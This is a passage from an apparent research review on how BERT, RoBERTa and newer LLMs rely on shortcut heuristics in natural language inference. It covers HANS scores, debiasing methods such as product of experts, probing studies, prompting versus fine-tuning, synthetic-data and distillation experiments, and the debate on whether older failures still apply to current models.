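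Neither objection holds for the three patterns that only BERT used. RoBERTa received the same edited pairs, so its probabilities should also have fallen if the edits had often changed the correct label, but they didn't. Both objections still apply to the six patterns that shifted both models' probabilities.

GPT-4o also usually removed several patterns at once. In one pair about temples in Nepal, it replaced "neither", "nor" and "no one" in the hypothesis with "cannot" and "unknown", and deleted "all" twice from the premise. The resulting shift can't be attributed to any one of these four patterns, so Ravuru and Srivastava call the shifts upper bounds on each pattern's own effect.

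The same edit shows how the test could also underestimate a model's reliance on the heuristic. "Cannot" is a negation too, but it wasn't on the pattern's word list. A model that associates negation in general with contradiction would hardly respond to this change.

That problem also affects the study's control experiment. On two film-review datasets, the procedure found patterns such as "awful" and "excellent" that strongly predicted the label, but removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. This shows that rewriting a text doesn't always make BERT less confident. But BERT may still rely on "awful", because an edit that keeps a review negative has to express the criticism in other words, and BERT may respond to those in the same way.

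### Discounting what a simple model already predicts

Most debiasing methods leave the text alone and change the training loss. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, use a method called product of experts. They first train a simple "bias-only" model on nothing but the suspected cue, such as word overlap. They then train the main model in combination with it, multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

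p_combined(label) ∝ p_main(label) × p_bias(label)

The loss depends on the combined prediction, but only the main model's weights change. At test time, the main model works alone.

Suppose the bias-only model sees a pair with high overlap and gives entailment 80%, neutral 10% and contradiction 10%. The main model is still undecided and gives each label a third, so the combined prediction is also 80%, 10% and 10%. Training raises the main model's score for the correct label with a force proportional to one minus the combined probability of that label:

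- If the correct label is entailment, the force is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. In ordinary training it would be 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.
- If the correct label is neutral, the force is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, again compared with 0.67.

The main model thus learns little from pairs whose label the cue already predicts and more from counterexamples. It also has to offset the bias-only model's prediction. For the combined probability of "neutral" to reach 80% here, the main model must assign it about 95%, if it splits the rest equally among the other labels.

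Other methods reweight the examples. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) multiplies each example's loss by (1 − b)², where b is the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. In the example above, the entailed pair gets a weight of 0.04 and the neutral pair 0.81, about 20 times as much. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) removes the need to name the cue in advance. It uses a very small BERT as the bias-only model, on the assumption that a weak model will mostly learn heuristics.

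Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the cue is independent of the rest of the input given the label. Clark and colleagues tested a case that breaks this condition by adding an artificial cue to MNLI, along with a second marker that showed whether the cue was reliable. When the cue was unreliable, the main model gave the label it pointed to an average probability of only 22.5%. The cue was random in those cases, so the correct figure was 33%. The main model had learned to offset the bias-only model's mistakes by favoring the other labels. Letting it learn how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example largely fixed this, raising the average to 34.5%.

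Overlap in real NLI pairs is unlikely to meet the independence condition either, because many entailments depend on the words the two sentences share. Product-of-experts training may therefore cause a model to discount overlap even where it is valid evidence.

### How much debiasing improves HANS scores

Ravuru and Srivastava used their verified patterns as input to a bias-only model. Their best method on HANS combined product of experts with extra weight for rare combinations of pattern and label. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three training runs.

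| | BERT, ordinary | BERT, debiased | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS overall | 52.4 ± 1.7% | 65.0 ± 4.4% | 74.5 ± 1.4% | 78.6 ± 0.6% |
| Non-entailed, lexical overlap | 9.5 ± 9.8% | 55.5 ± 18.5% | 80.5 ± 5.5% | 90.2 ± 3.4% |
| Non-entailed, subsequence | 1.4 ± 1.2% | 19.3 ± 5.3% | 30.2 ± 6.7% | 39.8 ± 6.8% |
| Non-entailed, constituent | 5.3 ± 0.9% | 34.7 ± 0.9% | 40.7 ± 4.4% | 55.2 ± 3.8% |

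BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by at most 1.2 points. Its gain on HANS was large but varied widely between runs. With plain product of experts, BERT's three runs scored 37%, 51% and 75% on the non-entailed overlap pairs.

Ordinary training choices can affect results as much as debiasing does. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI with two different training programs and no debiasing. It averaged 54% on HANS with the first and 69% with the second, a larger difference than the gain from debiasing in *UNMASK*. They suspect that batch size contributed to the greater variation between runs with the second program. A debiased model should therefore be compared with a baseline trained with the same code, which Ravuru and Srivastava provided.

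Bhargava and colleagues tried five strategies for improving performance on HANS. Two worked, one of them only for a single model:

- Larger models: with the first program, the larger BERT scored 72% and the larger RoBERTa 80%, compared with 54% and 73% for the smaller versions. Size alone isn't decisive, because BERT models with 4 to 42 million weights all stayed near 50%, while ALBERT, with 11 million, reached 67%.
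- Training on hard examples: they ranked MNLI pairs by how confident a model had been in the correct label during an earlier training run. The larger RoBERTa did well on both MNLI and HANS after training on about a quarter of the data, mostly hard pairs, but lost its gains on HANS when they added another 13%. They found no such subset for the smaller BERT.

The other three did not work:

- Separate encoders: BERT read the premise and the hypothesis separately, which Bhargava and colleagues hoped would encourage more abstract rules. Scores on HANS stayed between 50% and 53%, and accuracy on MNLI also fell.
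- Adapters: they froze the pre-trained weights and trained small added modules, to protect what the model had learned about language. The larger RoBERTa scored 76% on HANS, four points less than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the smaller one scored 57%, a loss of 16 points.
- Removing a cue from the finished representation: this method, HEX, projects BERT's output away from that of a simple model. BERT scored 51% on HANS and only 56% on MNLI, so the projection seems to have removed information that the task requires.

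The results for adapters and HEX come from single runs, so they are weak evidence given how much HANS scores vary between runs. But HEX's 27-point drop on MNLI is far too large to be due to the random seed, assuming MNLI scores vary as little with HEX as they do in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Better answers, more visible cues

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that information about the cue was easier to extract from debiased models. They trained simple probes on BERT's internal vectors to predict whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They measured how easily a probe learns this using the description length explained in the section on controlled training data, expressed as a compression ratio. A ratio of 2 means that encoding each yes-or-no answer takes half a bit instead of a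 whole one.

For overlap in MNLI, the ratio was 1.9 after pre-training, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. All eight debiased models scored higher than the ordinary model on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS, at 53% to 75% compared with 39%. Strengthening one debiasing method step by step also made overlap easier to extract. Across three datasets and three cues, models that improved more on difficult test sets usually had more extractable cues. Negation in MNLI was the exception, and each comparison covered only six to eight models.

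Nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is plural, became at most slightly easier to extract. The change was therefore fairly specific to the cues the methods were meant to counteract.

Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that debiasing makes predictions less biased but is a poor way to obtain unbiased representations. They add that the extra information isn't necessarily harmful. Word matching can be a step towards valid inference, as the study of BERT's "heuristic core" suggests. A model could also use the information for a new heuristic, such as answering "entailment" less often when all the words match. Probing can't distinguish between these two uses.

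The training method may partly explain the increase. To correct for a bias-only model's predictions, the main model has to detect which pairs that model will get wrong, and detecting overlap helps with this. But the increase isn't necessary for better answers, since on SNLI two debiased versions had lower ratios than the ordinary model and still improved on HANS.

### What replaces the heuristic

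A model can stop using a cue without getting better at inference. For example, a model that always gave the three labels the same probabilities would show no shift in the *UNMASK* test, because removing a pattern wouldn't affect its answer. But it would fail completely on contrast sets, where the answer has to change. A debiased model therefore needs to pass both kinds of test.

In one method that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, they retrained only BERT's final classifier, on data where each pattern occurred equally often with every label. The shifts caused by removing the patterns shrank by 62% on average. BERT had become less dependent on the patterns but had apparently learned nothing useful in their place, since it did no better on HANS and its accuracy on MNLI fell by 3.4 points.

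Product-of-experts training achieved more. It made BERT somewhat more reluctant to answer "entailment", but also taught it to tell many of the valid inferences in HANS from the invalid ones. Reluctance alone would have made BERT reject both at similar rates. The debiased BERT rejected 37% of the non-entailed pairs on average, up from 5%, but only roughly 6% of the entailed pairs. The 6% assumes an accuracy of about 94% on entailed pairs, which Ravuru and Srivastava's other scores imply, although they report more than 97%.

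This fits the "missed connection" hypothesis that BERT already represents some of the necessary grammar but needs training that leads it to use that grammar. The method gives MNLI's few counterexamples more influence but adds no new ones. Most of them contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, and BERT improved most on the pairs that test that heuristic. On the subsequence pairs, the debiased BERT still accepted four out of five invalid inferences.

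Models can also return to relying on cues when the input is poor. Bhargava and colleagues took MNLI pairs that fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa were unsure about and added random spelling errors. Accuracy rose by 12 to 36 points on entailed pairs and fell by 8 to 29 points on contradictions, even though the errors made many words harder to match, which might be expected to reduce answers of "entailment". They suggest that models rely on whatever overlap remains when they can no longer recognise subtler patterns. These models had not been debiased, so it is uncertain whether debiased ones would do the same.

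## Is fine-tuning the cause? Prompting and larger models

Most of the studies so far fine-tuned models of about BERT's size on NLI data. The failures they found could come from fine-tuning, from the small size of the models, or from the data. Comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning, which leaves a model's weights unchanged, is one way to separate these causes. In in-context learning, the prompt contains a few labelled examples and then an unlabelled one, and the model generates the missing label. The model can't learn patterns in how a dataset was written over thousands of training steps, but it may still pick up a heuristic from the examples in the prompt or have learned one in pre-training.

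### Prompting and fine-tuning the same models

Early comparisons favoured in-context learning over fine-tuning, but some compared GPT-3 with a RoBERTa model 500 times smaller. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on the same models, seven versions of OPT with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. In the main experiments, both methods used 16 examples, and the researchers repeated each experiment with ten different samples. They took the examples from RTE or from MNLI without its neutral pairs, and used HANS's lexical overlap pairs as the out-of-distribution test.

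A fine-tuning run produces many checkpoints, and the result depends on which one the researcher picks. When Mosbach and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best HANS score, many fine-tuned models did at least as well on HANS as on RTE or MNLI. When they picked the one with the best in-distribution score, only the largest models did well on HANS.

Choosing the checkpoint by in-distribution performance is fairer, because choosing it by HANS score uses information from the test. With the fairer method, fine-tuning scored 8 to 12 points higher than prompting on HANS at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. At 30 billion, it scored 2 points lower after training on RTE and the same after training on MNLI. At the four smallest sizes, fine-tuning and prompting differed by at most 3 points. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning beats prompting out of distribution at 30 billion parameters therefore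 seems to depend on using HANS to choose the checkpoint.

The paper shows the HANS scores only in plots, but they can be estimated from the published differences. With RTE examples, the five smallest prompted models all had the same average, as they would if each gave the same answer for every pair and scored 50%. If so, the largest prompted model scored about 61%, and the best fine-tuned size, 13 billion parameters, scored about 64%. The two methods generalised about equally well, but neither came close to solving the task.

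The comparison on PAWS is uninformative because the models had trouble even with the Quora questions. Only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better on those questions than a baseline that always gives the more common label, and the models also stayed near that baseline on PAWS.

Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 random HANS examples were enough to identify the good checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model, since scores on those examples had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set. Selecting checkpoints this way takes little data, but the researcher must already know which heuristic to test for. Larger models also improved on HANS with more fine-tuning examples, up to 128, whereas the smallest improved only in-distribution. Results were similar for Pythia, another family of models. With RTE examples, fine-tuning matched prompting at one size and beat it by 2 to 8 points at the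 other four.

Fine-tuning is therefore not inherently worse than prompting when the model and the examples are the same. But a model can't learn many of MNLI's peculiarities from 16 examples, so the experiment doesn't show what a large model learns from a larger sample of MNLI.

### Newer models trained on MNLI

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two larger models on 1,000 MNLI examples, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they tried two ways of using a written rule. One put the rule in front of every training example. It told the model not to predict entailment merely because the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. The other, a contrastive method, used this loss:

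L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − 0.1 L₋)

L₀ is the ordinary loss, L₊ is the loss when the correct rule precedes the example, and L₋ is the loss when an instruction to use the overlap heuristic precedes it. λ weights the extra terms. Subtracting L₋ discourages the model from giving the correct label when the prompt tells it to use the heuristic. None of the test prompts contained a rule.

| Model and training | MNLI, two labels | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed |
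|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rule in front | 91.7% | 98.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, contrastive | 91.5% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, rule in front | 92.8% | 99.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, contrastive | 92.9% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, both models still accepted more than half of the invalid inferences. They did much better than the original BERT, which averaged 12% on the non-entailed pairs, but no better than the much smaller RoBERTa in *UNMASK*, which averaged about 50%. Size alone evidently doesn't remove the problem. The MNLI scores can't be compared with BERT's 84%, because choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among three.

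The small training set may explain much of the failure. Counterexamples to the overlap heuristic are so rare in MNLI that 1,000 random pairs would contain fewer than two on average. Gao and colleagues also left the original weights fixed and trained small added modules. Bhargava and colleagues found that a similar technique lowered RoBERTa's HANS scores, although Mosbach and colleagues found that the kind of module Gao and colleagues used made little difference.

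The study has no HANS scores for the same Llama and Qwen models without fine-tuning, so its results don't show that these models lack the necessary grammar. The written rule barely helped when it only preceded the training examples, possibly because a model can ignore a rule if the examples are easy to label without it.

### Training data written by models

Much training data now comes from language models, and these models could exaggerate the heuristics in the text they learned from. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned one copy on MNLI to write new sentence pairs, and others as classifiers on 0 to 391,722 MNLI pairs. Then they trained the classifiers further on 18,020 to 73,080 of the new pairs.

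They expected accuracy to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS. This pattern was clear only for the classifier first trained on 20,000 MNLI pairs. The classifier trained on all of MNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic data. In most settings, further training on original MNLI pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than further training on synthetic pairs.

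The damage may have been limited because the synthetic data had about 12 counterexamples to the overlap heuristic per 10,000 pairs, twice as many as MNLI. Among pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, 92% of the synthetic ones were labelled entailment, compared with 90% of the originals, but such pairs were more common in the synthetic data. The generator's labels may be less reliable, since Zhang and Pavlick did not filter them for correctness. When they instead selected synthetic pairs so that all the entailed pairs, and no others, had this overlap, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero, so counterexamples matter for a model of that size too.

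In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the label probabilities of a larger "teacher". In *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, Kannangara and Dutta (2026) distilled DeBERTa and Qwen 2.5 models into students with about 71 million and 494 million parameters. With standard distillation, the students scored about 82% on MNLI but only 52% on HANS, barely better than guessing.

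Kannangara and Dutta then had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase each training pair five times, and gave more weight to pairs on which the teacher's predictions were stable. If D is the average disagreement between the teacher's predictions for the six versions, the weight is

w = exp(−D / τ)

where a smaller τ penalises disagreement more strongly. HANS accuracy rose to 61.5% for the DeBERTa student and 55.0% for the Qwen student. The paraphrases alone had already raised DeBERTa's score to 61.0%, so nearly all of its gain came from the added text. For Qwen, they gave 52.8%.

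More training data had a larger effect. These are results for the weighted method:

| Training examples | DeBERTa, MNLI | DeBERTa, HANS | Qwen, MNLI | Qwen, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.3% | 52.0% | 81.9% | 53.2% |
| 10,000 | 84.8% | 60.8% | 83.5% | 59.1% |
| 50,000 | 87.4% | 68.2% | 85.6% | 66.2% |

Ten times as much data added about 4 points on MNLI and 13 to 16 on HANS. One would expect this if HANS performance depends on rare examples that a small sample mostly leaves out, although the larger samples also contain more of every other kind of example.

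### Familiar hypotheses

Prompting avoids training on a dataset's artifacts, but a model can still learn a heuristic in pre-training. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that language models are more likely to label a hypothesis as entailed if they already label it true, which the paper calls attestation bias. It tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, with four worked examples in the prompt, on sentence pairs where the entailment holds in only one direction. For instance, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the reverse.

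"Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks" (McKenna et al., 2023) tested whether models' entailment answers depend on the premise or on whether they label the hypothesis true. It replaced the verb phrase of each premise with a random one and kept the names. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas". It also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true. The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had labelled the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM).

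Part of this effect may come from the wording of the question. The models had to judge whether the hypothesis is true given the premise, and a person who knows that Bush is a Texas politician might reasonably say yes. However, instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge changed little. About 10% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis, which may also explain part of the effect.

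McKenna and colleagues next replaced the names in the original pairs, which leaves the correct label unchanged. With common names from news text, GPT-3.5 recognised 55.3% of the valid entailments, down from 92.3%. They take this as evidence that names help a model retrieve memorised facts. But GPT-3.5 also accepted fewer invalid inferences. If half the pairs are entailed, as expected when each pair appears in both directions, its overall accuracy fell only from about 68% to 65%. The new names mainly made it less likely to answer "entailment". By the same calculation, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points for LLaMA and 8 for PaLM.

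The result is stronger when the original pairs are divided by whether belief gives the correct label. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when belief and the correct label agreed and 10.8 when they conflicted. LLaMA fell from 65.5 to 8.1 and PaLM from 79.1 to 31.5. Replacing names with placeholders such as "location X" reduced all three gaps. On RTE, however, PaLM lost less than 4 points, so how much the bias matters depends on the model and the dataset.

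With placeholders, the models relied more on another cue, word frequency. Specific words often entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run", and they tend to be rarer, so a premise with rarer wording than the hypothesis is weak evidence of entailment. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to label an unrelated premise as entailing the hypothesis if the premise had the rarer wording.

LLaMA and PaLM had only been pre-trained, so neither bias requires fine-tuning. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) also distinguishes attestation bias, which comes from pre-training, from hypothesis-only artifacts, which come from labelled data. It builds on the finding but does not repeat the experiment on newer models. The biomedical results of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis are only indirect evidence about newer models, because a model that can answer correctly without the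 evidence may still use it when it is provided. McKenna and colleagues accept that some performance remained after they controlled for both biases, and that it might reflect real inference.

### Frontier and reasoning models

In the study by Min, Yang and Wein, prompted GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS, while the Llama and Qwen models with ordinary fine-tuning scored 70% and 72%. Other tests of recent models use different tasks, but in some, a valid rule and a tempting heuristic also give different answers.

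*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and scored each answer against both the argument's validity and its believability. The models averaged 81.7% on validity and 56.2% on believability, and six exceeded 95% on validity. A model that reasons correctly should disagree with believability whenever a valid argument is implausible or an invalid one is plausible, so the large gap between the best models' two scores is a sign of success. The paper instead interprets the lower score as difficulty with judging plausibility. The two smallest Llama models matched believability better than validity, by 8.5 and 14.5 points, which is consistent with reliance on plausibility.

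Complex grammar can still cause errors. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on nested sentences like the one in its title, some plausible and some implausible. On the hardest questions about the most complex sentences, Claude scored 18.0% for plausible sentences and 15.6% for implausible ones. When it generated reasoning before answering, it scored 58.8% and 60.8%. The scores for the two kinds of sentence were so close that plausibility can't be the main reason for these errors. On easy questions about the same sentences, reasoning raised Claude's score by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and 13.7 points for plausible ones, but it helped Gemini and DeepSeek more with plausible sentences.

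Good performance also doesn't always carry over between models or formats. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025), GPT-5 scored at least 99.5% without examples on reasoning problems at every depth from zero to nine. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 44.5% without examples, and 47.0% with five, on depth-zero problems that were not in natural language. All the depth-zero problems had the same correct label, so always giving that label would have scored 100%. Because these were the shallowest problems, Claude's failure may have more to do with the unfamiliar format than with long chains of inference.

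A model can also judge the evidence correctly but not use that judgement in its answer. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new information that weakened a conclusion, then asked whether the conclusion still followed and what effect the information had. GPT-5-mini identified the weakening in 95.4% of cases but answered correctly about the conclusion in only 20.3%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Evidence can weaken a conclusion without defeating it, so some of the gap may reflect a different threshold for answering "yes". But most models did worse on the conclusion when the question about the effect came first, which a fixed threshold would not explain.

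### How far old failures carry

These mixed results bear on a dispute about how to cite older studies. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers often present the failures of weak models as limits of current technology. His main example is a 2017 study that confused reading-comprehension systems by adding misleading sentences. The best system in that study scored 39 on one of its two test sets. The pre-trained models BERT and XLNet later scored 64 and 69, yet researchers continued to cite the study as evidence about "current" systems.

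Research analyzing models' failures can lag behind the release of new models. Bowman sampled ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after summer 2019 and five studied only BERT. On the pronoun puzzles in SuperGLUE, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. A reader who assumed that BERT's failures also applied to DeBERTa could wrongly conclude that DeBERTa's successes were an illusion.

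Bowman also objects to using absolute scores on test sets whose examples were selected because a model got them wrong, such as ANLI. Because people sometimes disagree about labels, the same method could produce a test set on which a careful person would score 0%. He thinks underclaiming is dangerous because it makes researchers less credible to those who deploy useful but harmful systems and leaves society less prepared for more capable ones.

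Bowman's argument is a good reason not to infer a current model's behaviour from BERT's HANS scores. It doesn't show that newer models have overcome the problem, and Bowman doesn't claim that they have. He considers exaggerated claims of success harmful too. The 2026 results for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 show that some newer models still have the problem after fine-tuning on a small sample.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, is more sceptical. He argues that language models do well on NLI data like their training data but decline quickly on other data, and that this suggests pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. His evidence includes BERT's drop in performance on other NLI datasets and the word-deletion experiments by Talman and colleagues. For newer models, he cites a 2024 study of sentence pairs from computer science papers. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on that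 data, had an F1 score of 77.2, compared with 79.8 for non-experts and 89.3 for experts. Llama-2, prompted with three examples, scored 51.8.

Bowman's objection applies here, since Llama-2 dates from 2023 and the other models are older. The study also gives little evidence of a rapid decline, because RoBERTa lost only about 2 points when tested on a different branch of computer science. Lappin's paper also describes how GPT-2 and RoBERTa fell below chance on verb agreement in long nested sentences. In a later study, a larger model given two examples in the prompt outperformed people on almost all such structures.

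Lappin could reply that a model can master grammar without being able to reason about the world, and that this distinction is central to his argument. He also cites weaknesses in newer models, including GPT-4o, whose accuracy on reworded planning problems fell quickly as the problems got larger. But those problems are computationally hard, the study had no human comparison, and the results provide little evidence about whether a model can detect that a subject and object have been swapped.
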